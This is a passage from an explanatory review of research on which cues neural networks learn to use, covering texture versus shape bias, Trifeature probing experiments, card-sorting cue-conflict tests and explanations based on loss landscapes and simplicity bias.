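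The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which includes a wall of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles from small details of their necks and labels would look texture-biased in the first group's experiment and dependent on local shape in the second's. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that relies on small details and makes little use of how they fit together.

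### Other images and another score

To test whether people can recognise both cues in the 2018 images, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture of each image. Accuracy was 78% for shape and only 42% for texture. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore arise partly because people could not identify some of the textures. That would also explain why, in a 2018 control experiment, people told to ignore shape and answer by texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

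The replacement that Kim and colleagues propose, called REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each show one cue. The shape images are white contours on black, drawn from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from the interiors of objects in ten other categories, such as strawberries. For each image, the researchers find the rank r of the correct label among all of the network's possible answers and average 1/r over the set:

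sensitivity = average of 1/r

A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2 and a correct hundredth choice as 1/100. Shape and texture each get their own score.

The new measure ranks the networks in a considerably different order. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the one with the highest shape bias on the 2018 images had the lowest shape sensitivity. The following table shows this network and four others.

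| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias, 2018 images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, strongest setting of one type | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Mixed images, one of several recipes | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Stylized and ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then ordinary photographs only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

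Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes designed to mislead the network. Mixed-image training blends photographs or pastes part of one into another. It produced the network with the highest shape sensitivity of the 32, although that network's shape bias on the 2018 images is slightly below the standard network's. The two measures also rank architectures differently. Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, has higher shape sensitivity than the plain vision transformer but lower shape bias on the 2018 images.

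Kim and colleagues judge a test partly by whether it gives the results they expect. They assume that certain kinds of training should increase reliance on shape and that adversarial training should not. Results from REFINED-BIAS match these assumptions, while results from the 2018 images often do not. The suppression measure of Burgert and colleagues also fails by this standard, because it does not show the expected shift after training with shape-focused augmentation. The argument depends on these assumptions, and adversarial training might really make networks favour shape when the cues disagree.

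The two tests also measure different things. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, so it contains no conflict items. Its contour drawings look very unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had turned to style transfer to avoid this problem, after convolutional networks did badly on silhouettes and edge drawings. Kim and colleagues reply that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks still get 46% of the REFINED-BIAS shape images right on the first guess. On the 2018 images, the first choice of such networks among all labels is the shape category only 4% of the time and the texture category 21%.

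### What remains of the 2018 result

The finding that networks trained on photographs favour texture over shape has held up. Hermann et al. and Kim et al. both found a shape bias of about 20% to 22% for a standard ResNet-50 on the same images. The size of the gap between networks and people is less certain, because the icons, the backgrounds and the poorly recognisable textures could all have widened it.

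The two papers disagree less about whether the texture bias is inherent than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the ImageNet training data, and they showed that the same architecture could learn to rely on shape when trained on stylized images. Burgert and colleagues argue mainly against a stronger claim about convolutional networks that became associated with the 2018 experiment.

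The weakest part of the original paper is its claim that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy. The network that beat the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, by 76.7% to 76.1%, had trained on stylized and ordinary photographs together and then on ordinary ones alone. Kim and colleagues later measured its shape bias at 23%, almost the same as the standard network's 22%, so the stylized images may have helped by adding variety to the training data. The network with a shape bias of 81% had an accuracy of only 60.2%. It was more robust than the standard network to most kinds of image distortion, but this too could come from the varied textures it saw in training.

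### Vision-language models and prompts

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, to a language model that answers questions about the image. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), including Geirhos, tested a range of these models on the 2018 images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They report both the ratio and the share of images on which a model's answer matched either cue, which addresses the first fault in the toy example above.

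When asked which of 16 lettered options best described each image, the models had shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. Models that could also do a captioning task averaged 61.6% on the multiple-choice task and 63.9% on captioning. These figures are far above ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% and far below the human figure of 96%. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures may not hold for the much more capable systems that have since replaced them.

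Much of this shape bias seems to come from the vision encoder. Many of the models use a version of CLIP, and one common version has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. The researchers compared 11 models with their own encoders and found a significant difference in shape bias in only four. Two of these models had a higher shape bias than their encoders, by 4.2 and 7.4 points, and two had a lower one, by 3.9 and 9.5 points. The language model can therefore raise or lower shape bias.

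Training with language may make the encoder itself rely more on shape. In the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues, CLIP's results were closest to people's. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in encoders trained with language guidance on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. CLIP is weak evidence for the effect of language alone, because its training set of 400 million image-caption pairs also has far more images than ImageNet.

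Prompts can shift a model's answers without any retraining. Gavrikov and colleagues tried handwritten instructions, such as asking the model to identify the primary shape in the image. They also had a second language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting accuracy and shape bias as feedback. Prompting moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% without significantly changing accuracy. The stable accuracy matters because a model could otherwise raise its shape bias by mislabelling images that it used to classify by texture, as network R does. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape, and even when asked directly for shape, the models stayed well below the human figure.

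## Colour, shape and texture in the Trifeature images

Hermann and Lampinen generated their own images, called Trifeature, so that they could control how well each cue predicted the label. Each image shows one of ten shapes, such as a triangle or a trapezoid, in one of ten textures, such as stripes or a grid, and one of ten colours. The shape has a random position and a random angle, up to 45 degrees either way. The texture has its own random angle, and a patch of 10 × 10 pixels is enough to identify it. The full set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images. Other researchers still use it. For example, *SynCo*, a 2026 paper on learning from paired inputs, tests its method on pairs of Trifeature images.

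The researchers could control how often two properties occurred together. To correlate shape with colour, they randomly assigned each shape a colour, for example red for triangles and orange for trapezoids, and set the probability that an image had its shape's assigned colour. At a probability of 0.5, half the triangles are red. At 0.1, shape and colour are unrelated. At 1, every triangle is red, so the two cues are fully confounded. The researchers correlated shape with texture in the same way.

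They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights on sets of 4,900 of these images, using seven of the ten values of each property. They also narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers to 29 units each, to suit the small number of classes. The images used to check accuracy included values of irrelevant properties that the network had not seen. The correlation between the cues was the same as in training, though, so when the cues were fully confounded, these images included no conflict items either.

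To find out what the networks represented, the researchers trained linear probes on their upper layers. In AlexNet these were the last convolutional layer and the two layers after it, and in ResNet-50 they were the layers just before and after the final averaging step. The probes used images in which colour, shape and texture were uncorrelated, because a probe can succeed on one feature by reading a correlated one, as *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) points out. If every triangle in the probe's images were red, a probe for shape could read colour instead.

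### Decoding from random weights

Probes on untrained networks identified all three properties well above the 14.3% expected by chance. In both architectures, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Accuracy fell for all three properties in AlexNet's later layers. Results were similar for the Navon figures, which are large letters built from small ones. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large letter and the small one, out of 23 possible letters, with over 60% accuracy.

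Colour survives random processing because a random filter multiplies the red, green and blue values of each pixel by fixed numbers, so a red patch produces a different response from a blue one wherever it appears. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper suggested that the order partly reflects how much fine detail each cue needs. Blurring an image leaves its colour recognisable but damages shape and texture more, and texture depends on finer detail than shape.

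The researchers then trained networks to classify one property while the other two varied independently. The trained property became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other two became harder to decode but stayed above chance. The researchers call these changes enhancement and suppression.

### Training on two perfect cues

When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, probes decoded colour from the trained AlexNet almost without error and shape much less accurately. Shape was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer and the layer after it than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was considerably easier to decode than texture, and texture was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer than before training. ResNet-50 gave the same two rankings. Hermann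 and Lampinen concluded that networks favour colour over shape and shape over texture, and that they tend to use the cue that is easiest to decode before training. They suggested probing untrained networks as a low-compute way to predict which cues a network might use.

Colour could already be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before training, so a near-perfect score there afterwards doesn't show that the network had learned to use it. Even if training had changed nothing, the probes would have ranked colour above shape. The drop in how well shape could be decoded is more informative, because training on shape alone made shape easier to decode. A network that relied mainly on shape should therefore have shown an increase.

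Conflict items, such as an orange triangle for a network trained on red triangles and orange trapezoids, would have tested the claim directly, and the full set of 100,000 images included many of them. Because the test did not use them, we have to infer which cue the network used from what its upper layers represented. The inference is plausible, and the card-sorting experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, covered in the next section, also found a preference for colour.

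The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the researchers used the same initial weights across the image experiments and averaged results over five networks trained on different splits of the images. Other initial weights might occasionally have favoured shape over colour.

### One perfect cue and one imperfect cue

The researchers also trained networks on datasets in which one property always predicted the label and another matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They expected the imperfect cue to become easier to decode as its reliability rose. Training always made the perfect cue easier to decode, but the decodability of the imperfect one usually stayed at its untrained level or fell below it, and the change was about the same at most probabilities. The imperfect cue became slightly easier to decode only at 0.9.

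Suppression makes sense here, because an optimal classifier with a perfect cue gains nothing from an imperfect one. The slight enhancement at 0.9 is harder to explain. An imperfect cue may be useful early in training, before the network has fully learned the perfect one, and leave a trace in the weights. The image experiments can't test this because their decodability results cover only the finished networks.

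### An easy cue against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 bits, each 0 or 1, rather than images to set an easy, unreliable cue against a harder, more reliable one. The first 16 bits carried the easy cue, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 carried the harder cue, based on XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
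|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither bit alone helps predict XOR, which is 1 half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and likewise for the second. No weighted sum of the two bits works either. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. The first row of the table requires t to be at least 0. The middle rows require w₁ and w₂ to each exceed t, so their sum exceeds 2t and therefore t. This contradicts the last row, which requires the sum to be at most t. A network therefore needs at least one hidden layer to compute XOR.

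The researchers generated the data as follows:

1. They gave half the examples the label 1 and half the label 0.
2. For the XOR cue, they flipped a copy of the label with probability 0.1, then picked the second 16 bits at random from those whose XOR matched the copy. This gave the cue a predictivity of 0.9.
3. They did the same for the easy cue, with a flip probability that varied from one dataset to the next, so that its predictivity ranged from 0.5, which is chance, to 1.

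They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each cue by testing it on data in which the other cue was uninformative. The two cues conflict in half of these test items, so this tests the network's behaviour, unlike the probes in the image experiments.

The network relied on XOR when the easy cue had low predictivity, but it switched to the easy cue before the two were equally reliable. When the easy cue's predictivity was 0.8, the network already relied more on it than on the XOR cue, which was right nine times in ten. An optimal classifier would follow XOR whenever the cues disagreed, because the odds that XOR was right would be 9 to 4, as in the introduction's example.

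A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this preference. The 16 bits that carry XOR contain 120 possible pairs. In 256 examples, the XOR of the right pair would match the label about 90% of the time, and that of a wrong pair about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A program that checked every pair would almost always find the right one, but gradient descent doesn't search this way. Neither bit of the XOR pair is related to the label by itself, so at the start of training only units that already happen to combine the two bits get a consistent signal, whereas the easy cue gives a consistent signal from the first step.

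The course of training fits this account. When the easy cue's predictivity was 0.65, a probe decoded it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but decoded the XOR cue only at chance, 50%. The network learned the easy cue first. It relied on that cue less as it learned XOR but still used it, and at the end of training it used XOR less than 80% of the time. The easy cue was more decodable before training at every level of predictivity, yet the network relied on XOR when the easy cue was unreliable enough. Decodability before training therefore does not always predict which cue a network will use.

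Probes could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but they could decode XOR only when the network was using it. Probes with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better. A probe could still decode a single bit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the input that didn't help with the task, so the network kept much of the information about the bits without computing their XOR.

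### How similar the trained networks are

Networks that learn the same cue may still represent it differently. The researchers measured this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They showed two networks the same images and, for each network, calculated how different its activations were for every pair of images. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between their two lists of differences. These are the results for networks trained on Trifeature images with uncorrelated properties:

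| Networks compared | Average similarity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |

Networks trained on texture, the hardest property to decode before training, resembled one another less than untrained networks did. Likewise, in the bit experiments, networks that had to rely on XOR resembled one another much less than networks trained on a perfectly predictive easy cue did.

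The researchers explain this with two small networks that both compute XOR using two hidden units. In the first network, one unit computes OR, which is on if either bit is 1, and the other computes AND, which is on if both are. In the second, one unit is on for the input 01 and the other for 10, the two inputs whose XOR is 1.

| Bits | OR unit | AND unit | Unit for "1, 0" | Unit for "0, 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
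| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR/AND network, the inputs "0, 1" and "1, 0" produce identical activations, and "0, 0" and "1, 1" are the furthest apart. In the other network, "0, 0" and "1, 1" produce identical activations, and "0, 1" and "1, 0" are the furthest apart. The two networks give the same answer to every input, but the differences in activation between pairs of inputs are negatively correlated across the networks. An easy cue leaves less room for such variation. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that a linear transformation can convert any natural representation of a linear feature into any other, which is not true of XOR.

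Similarity scores can also fail to show that a network has learned a cue. Networks trained to report both the easy cue and XOR scored as very similar to networks trained on the easy cue alone. In a related experiment described by Lampinen and colleagues, a network learned both an easy and a hard feature perfectly, but the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variation in its activations before the output and the hard one for about 5%. A network may therefore have learned a feature that accounts for little of the variation.

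### How far the forecast can be trusted

The rule that the more decodable cue wins rests on very few comparisons. The researchers confounded shape with colour and shape with texture, but did not report a network trained on confounded colour and texture. Random guessing would predict both results correctly one time in four. ResNet-50 agreed with AlexNet, but this is only partly independent evidence because both networks saw the same kinds of image. The bit experiment adds a third comparison.

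One NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper objected that the results followed from how hard each property was to recognise. The reviewer considered colour the easiest and texture the hardest, and so expected any model to rank them that way. Another reviewer replied that the experiments were explicitly about ease of learning. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper as good overall but listed two concerns left unaddressed: the uncontrolled difficulty of the cues and whether the results would carry over to real images.

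The reviewer's objection leaves intact the claim that easy cues win, which is close to what the researchers were arguing, but it shows that the images can't establish decodability from an untrained network as the right measure of ease. The number of training steps each cue needs, or its robustness to blurring, might have predicted the results equally well. A better test would change the difficulty of the cues, for example by using ten similar shades of red and bolder shapes. If shape then became easier to decode than colour before training, the rule would predict that shape would win.

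The ranking also depends on the images, so the preference for shape over texture in Trifeature does not hold for networks in general. Networks trained on photographs favoured texture, perhaps because it is the more predictive cue there, and Trifeature shapes are probably easier to recognise than the outlines of real objects.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape all at once. Both plain convolutional networks and ResNets learned colour fastest, then texture, then shape. Colour accounted for the largest share of the variation in activations in the plain networks, but shape did in the ResNets. The cue a network learns first therefore isn't always the one it ends up representing most strongly. Because these networks had to learn all three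 properties, the experiment doesn't show which cue a network would use if one were enough.

### Forecasts from other properties of untrained networks

Later researchers tried to predict a network's choice of cue from its behaviour before training, though they used measures other than a probe's accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found that many convolutional networks have trouble learning some very simple patterns. A pattern here is a set of small changes to the pixels, written as a vector v, that is added to an image for one label and subtracted for the other. A weighted sum of the pixels can detect any such pattern, but a network learns some far more easily than others. Its sensitivity to a pattern before training is

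α(v) = average of (v · ∇f)² over random initial weights

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. The larger α(v) is, the more the output of a typical untrained network changes when the pattern is added.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) used this measure in a cue-conflict experiment in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. They added a fourth channel of noise to each photograph, containing a pattern v that matched the label. A network could therefore use either the photograph or the pattern, and they measured its reliance on each by blanking out the other.

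A network without convolutions always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only when they were highly sensitive to it before training. Otherwise they used the photographs, although that lowered their test accuracy and required a much more complex rule. This contradicts the assumption that networks choose the simplest rule, but their sensitivity before training did predict which cue they used. The researchers set the strength of the noise to produce a clear switch between the two cues, so the experiment shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

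The activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum, also affects what an untrained network computes. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks with random weights compute. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, nearly always computed simple functions, while some other activations produced more complex functions as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. The complexity of the functions networks computed before training correlated strongly with the complexity of the functions they computed after training.

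*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a test of this idea on images that combine a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predict the label. ReLU networks relied mostly on the digit, and other activation functions could shift them towards the photograph. But the shift was incomplete, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler cue. A forecast based only on the untrained network would miss this effect.

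*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn whichever feature accounts for the most variance in the raw data. Its example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, in which the label depends on whether the digit is below 5 and the colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the pixels. Measuring this variance takes little computation and no network, but the result depends on how the images encode each cue. Making the same digits larger or brighter would change the variance without changing how well they predict the label. Researchers could use Trifeature images, where they control the size, colour and reliability of every cue, to test whether the network's choice would change too.

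## Several equally valid cues at once: the card-sorting test for networks

Hermann and Lampinen inferred which cue a network used from its internal representations. Scimeca and colleagues instead looked at the network's answers on conflict items, and they trained on up to four equally valid cues at once. They based the design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards that differ in the colour, number and shape of their symbols. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong, and later changes the sorting rule. Psychologists use the test to study how flexibly people switch rules. The version for networks also uses items that fit several rules, but the rule never changes, so it tests only which rule a network has learned to use.

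### The grid and its diagonal

Each cue has L values, numbered 1 to L. Three colours and three shapes make a grid of nine kinds of image. The training set contains only the diagonal of this grid, where the colour and shape numbers match: red squares labelled 1, green ellipses labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. The table shows how a network that uses only colour would label all nine.

| | Square (1) | Ellipse (2) | Triangle (3) |
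|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1, in training | 1 | 1 |
| Green (2) | 2 | 2, in training | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 3 | 3 | 3, in training |

The researchers test the network on every cell, including the off-diagonal ones, and compute an unbiased accuracy for each cue. For colour, they compare each answer with the number of its row. All nine match, so the score is 100%. For shape, they compare the same answers with the numbers of the columns. Only the three diagonal cells match, so the score is 3/9, or 33.3%. With K cues, the general formula is

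unbiased accuracy for cue k = (1/Lᴷ) × sum over all cells of P(answer = value of cue k in that cell)

Every cell counts equally, so no cue gains from being common in the test images or from its correlation with another cue.

A high score for one cue limits the scores for the others. A network that answers by colour on 95% of the images can score at most 38.3% for shape, because the two cues agree on 33.3% of the images and the network departs from colour on another 5%. A shape score slightly above 33.3% therefore shows that the network uses shape only occasionally.

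### What the networks chose

Scimeca and colleagues built their grids from two image collections. DSprites contains 737,280 pictures of simple shapes on a black background, which vary in shape, size, orientation and position. They drew each picture in four colours and merged the labels of orientations that look identical because of symmetry, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. UTKFace contains photographs of faces annotated with age, gender and ethnicity.

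The cue with the fewest values sets L. L is 3 for DSprites, which has three shapes, and 2 for the faces, which are annotated with two genders. The researchers used only some values of the other cues, and divided continuous cues, such as age, into intervals with equal numbers of images. With four cues of three values each, the DSprites grid has 81 cells, and the training set covers three of them.

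They trained three kinds of network on each diagonal set: a feed-forward network with five hidden layers and no convolutions, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They trained each kind ten times per set, from different initial weights.

| Network | DSprites | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Colour near 100%, other cues about 33.3% | Ethnicity, then gender, then age |
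| ResNet-20 | Colour first by far, with some use of scale, then shape, then orientation | Ethnicity, then gender, then age |
| ViT | Colour near 100%, other cues about 33.3% | Ethnicity, then gender, then age |

The scores varied little between runs. The feed-forward network varied somewhat more on faces, but the order of the cues stayed the same. Three very different architectures agreed, which suggests that the preference depends mainly on the cues and how the images present them.

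The ordering on DSprites fits Feinman and Lake's explanation that colour is easier to learn than shape because a single pixel can reveal an object's colour. Scale falls between the two, since a network can roughly estimate an object's size by adding up the lit pixels. Hermann and Lampinen's rule that networks learn to use the cue that is easiest to decode before training would also put colour first.

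When the researchers left colour out of the set of matched cues and let it vary at random, scale became the dominant cue. On the faces, gender became dominant when they left out ethnicity. The order of the remaining cues did not change. A network that follows colour can therefore learn other cues when colour doesn't predict the label, much as the ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs learned to use shape.

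The results on faces are harder to interpret. The networks classified the diagonal faces almost perfectly, but no single cue explained that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled, as the rats in the maze used the smell of paint. That is possible, since hairstyle, for example, could vary with all three labelled cues. But a network could also reach that accuracy without a hidden cue, by combining the labelled ones. If it follows the majority of ethnicity, gender and age, it gets every diagonal face right, because the cues agree there. Each cue is outvoted in two of the six off-diagonal cells, so the network scores (2 + 4)/8, or 75%, for each cue.

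The face cues may also differ in how reliably a photograph shows them, although all three match the label perfectly in the annotations. Dividing age into two intervals puts people of nearly the same age, whose faces may look alike, in different classes. This could explain some of the preference for ethnicity over age. The researchers themselves connect ethnicity to skin colour and so to the preference for colour in DSprites. They warn that a network may adopt a sensitive attribute as a shortcut even when other cues predict the label equally well.

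A later experiment supports this explanation, though it doesn't isolate skin colour. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained groups of 100 ResNet-18 networks on diagonal sets and recorded which cue each network scored highest on. All 100 followed colour on DSprites, ethnicity on UTKFace, and pale skin rather than an oval face on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers then penalised the networks for agreeing on images where the cues conflicted. Even with the most effective of five penalties, 84% of the DSprites networks followed colour, and average accuracy on ordinary validation images fell from 100% to 73%. Recording only the top cue hides any partial use of the others, but the result shows how hard it is to move networks away from colour by encouraging variety alone.

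### Looking around the solutions

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the loss surface, which gives the training error for every possible setting of a network's weights. Training moves downhill on this surface. Many settings have almost no error on the diagonal images. Some of these compute the colour rule, some the shape rule, and others a mixture. If colour settings fill a much larger part of the surface, training might be more likely to end up in one. Flatness could matter too, because training takes noisy steps and may leave a narrow valley more easily than a wide one.

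To compare the regions, the researchers needed networks that used the unpopular cues, which training on the diagonal rarely produces. They therefore trained on the whole grid, with labels that followed one cue, such as orientation. The resulting network also fits the diagonal images, because orientation gives the right answer there. They trained the colour networks the same way, so that both kinds learned from the same amount of data.

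They then studied the loss on the diagonal images around each ResNet-20 solution. In three-dimensional plots, the surface looks wide and flat around the colour solution, and narrower and steeper around the orientation solution. On faces, the ethnicity solution looks only slightly flatter than the age solution. These plots are qualitative and show the surface along two random directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

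An appendix adds a numerical measure of curvature. The researchers moved the weights a short distance ε in 100 random directions and calculated

curvature ≈ (average loss after the move − loss before it) / ε²

On DSprites, the loss rose most sharply around the orientation solution, which fits orientation's last place in the networks' order of preference. On faces, flatness fails to predict the order, because the networks preferred gender to age even though the loss was steeper around the gender solution. Curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In a plain ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature but not the outputs.

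The next test measured each solution's basin of attraction, the region of starting points from which training leads back to the same cue. The researchers took a network that used a given cue, changed its weights by a random amount, and trained it for 50 more epochs (passes through the training set). Networks that had used colour still used it after large changes. Those that had used shape, scale or orientation switched to colour as the changes grew. On faces, networks retrained for 50 epochs after large changes did not clearly use any one cue.

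The researchers also connected pairs of solutions by curved paths along which the loss on the diagonal images stayed near zero. They fixed the two ends of each curve and adjusted a third point that controlled its bend. Networks along a path usually switched cues once, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, they followed colour until near the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, they also followed ethnicity for longer than they followed gender.

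| Measure | DSprites | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Preference in training | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Basin size, largest first | Colour, shape, scale, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Curvature | Orientation steepest | Gender steepest |
| Smallest network that learned the cue | 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape, over 273,000 for orientation | Not estimated |

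Ranking the cues by their basins puts shape before scale, the reverse of the preference in training. The basins are also only partly independent evidence of the network's preferences, because the researchers measure a basin by where training ends. Finding that many starting points lead to colour therefore comes close to restating the preference for colour. The new finding is that training abandons a working shape rule after a large enough disturbance, even though the diagonal images are all consistent with that rule.

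### How complex is a cue?

The last row of the table is the basis of the researchers' explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print "01" a million times, whereas a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list of results. For a cue, the researchers use the complexity of the simplest function that assigns the cue's labels to the training images with almost no error:

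K(cue) = smallest K(f) among functions f whose error on the cue's labels is below δ

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers used a substitute. They trained versions of ResNet-20 with different widths to label each cue and counted the weights in the smallest one with a training error below 1%. Ranking the cues by this count matched the networks' order of preference exactly. A random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence. They made no such estimate for the faces, where it could have tested the explanation on a second ordering.

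The substitute is also crude. Each estimate for the first three cues is nearly four times the previous one. Doubling the width of a convolutional network increases its number of weights by about the same factor, so the search probably tried only a few sizes. A small network may also fail because gradient descent can't find suitable weights, even if they exist, so the count combines the complexity of a cue with the difficulty of learning it. None of the networks tried learned orientation to the required accuracy. If the orientation solution in the landscape comparisons also fitted its labels imperfectly, its steep surroundings might partly reflect that poor fit.

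The link from complexity to the landscape comes from earlier theoretical work on networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability p(f) that such a network computes a function f obeys an approximate bound:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b do not depend on f, and a is positive. With a = 1, adding ten bits to a function's complexity lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,000, so complex functions must be rare among random weights. But the bound is only an upper limit, so any particular simple function may still be rare. The bound also doesn't cover gradient descent, which starts from one random set of weights and adjusts them to reduce the error.

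Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test complexity as a predictor without counting weights. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N training examples. A simple but unreliable rule has a low fixed cost and a higher cost per example, so the better rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds

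extra bits to describe the better rule / bits that it saves per example

For example, if a digit's shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than its colour but saves 0.4 bits per example, the network should switch from colour to shape at 5,000 examples. The description length was estimated by repeatedly training a network on a growing set of examples, testing its predictions on the next batch, and adding up the excess error until the network had learned the rule, so a cue that a network learns from few examples gets a short description.

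They tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, in which shape, colour and a small watermark each carried information about the label. Across settings with different cue reliabilities and different numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. On a fully confounded set, both rules are perfect, so neither has an accuracy advantage. The formula then implies that the network will use the simpler cue however many diagonal images it sees, which agrees with the card-sorting results. But the formula measures a cue's simplicity by how quickly networks learn it, so its success supports the idea that networks use what they learn easily. It doesn't show that solutions using simple cues occupy more of the landscape.

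### Does abundance decide the choice?

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions for the preferred cues are far more abundant, but they didn't measure the volume of any solution set. Distances along a path or out from a solution are a poor guide to volume when there are many weights. In 273,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.01^273,000, or about 10^1,180. A small error in a basin's estimated width could therefore completely change its estimated volume.

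A related idea, the volume hypothesis, holds that networks generalise well because most of the weight settings that fit the training data do. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments that disagree. In one, researchers drew random weights until a network classified up to 32 training examples correctly, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. In the other, which used much more data, estimates of volume supported the hypothesis in most cases.

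Pakman and colleagues looked at the range in between, with 30, 300 or 600 training images of digits or clothing. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. With little data, training finds better solutions than the most common ones, so abundance alone doesn't determine the outcome. They also argue that abundance is best seen as a consequence of a network's bias towards simple functions. If so, it accompanies the preference for colour and isn't a separate cause of it.

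It is unclear where a diagonal set falls in this range. It may have tens of thousands of images, but they all come from a few cells of the grid, and adding more gives no information about the other cells. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimates basin volume by sampling and finds that solutions learned from a large dataset occupy small regions of a smaller dataset's loss surface, yet can generalise better than solutions in the larger, flatter regions. Adding data shrinks the competing regions until those of the better solutions are the largest. Adding diagonal images can't favour shape over colour in this way, because the colour rule labels them all correctly. The result also supports training both kinds of solution on the whole grid, since a colour network trained on less data might have looked flatter for that reason alone.

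Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flatter regions, improved networks' representation of the harder cue. If flatness caused networks to use easy cues, the method should have made them neglect the harder cue even more. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. On CelebA, where the cues were hair colour and gender, a linear probe's error on gender fell from 20.9% to 15.1%. In photographs of birds on land or water, its error on the harder cue fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, a difference within the variation between runs.

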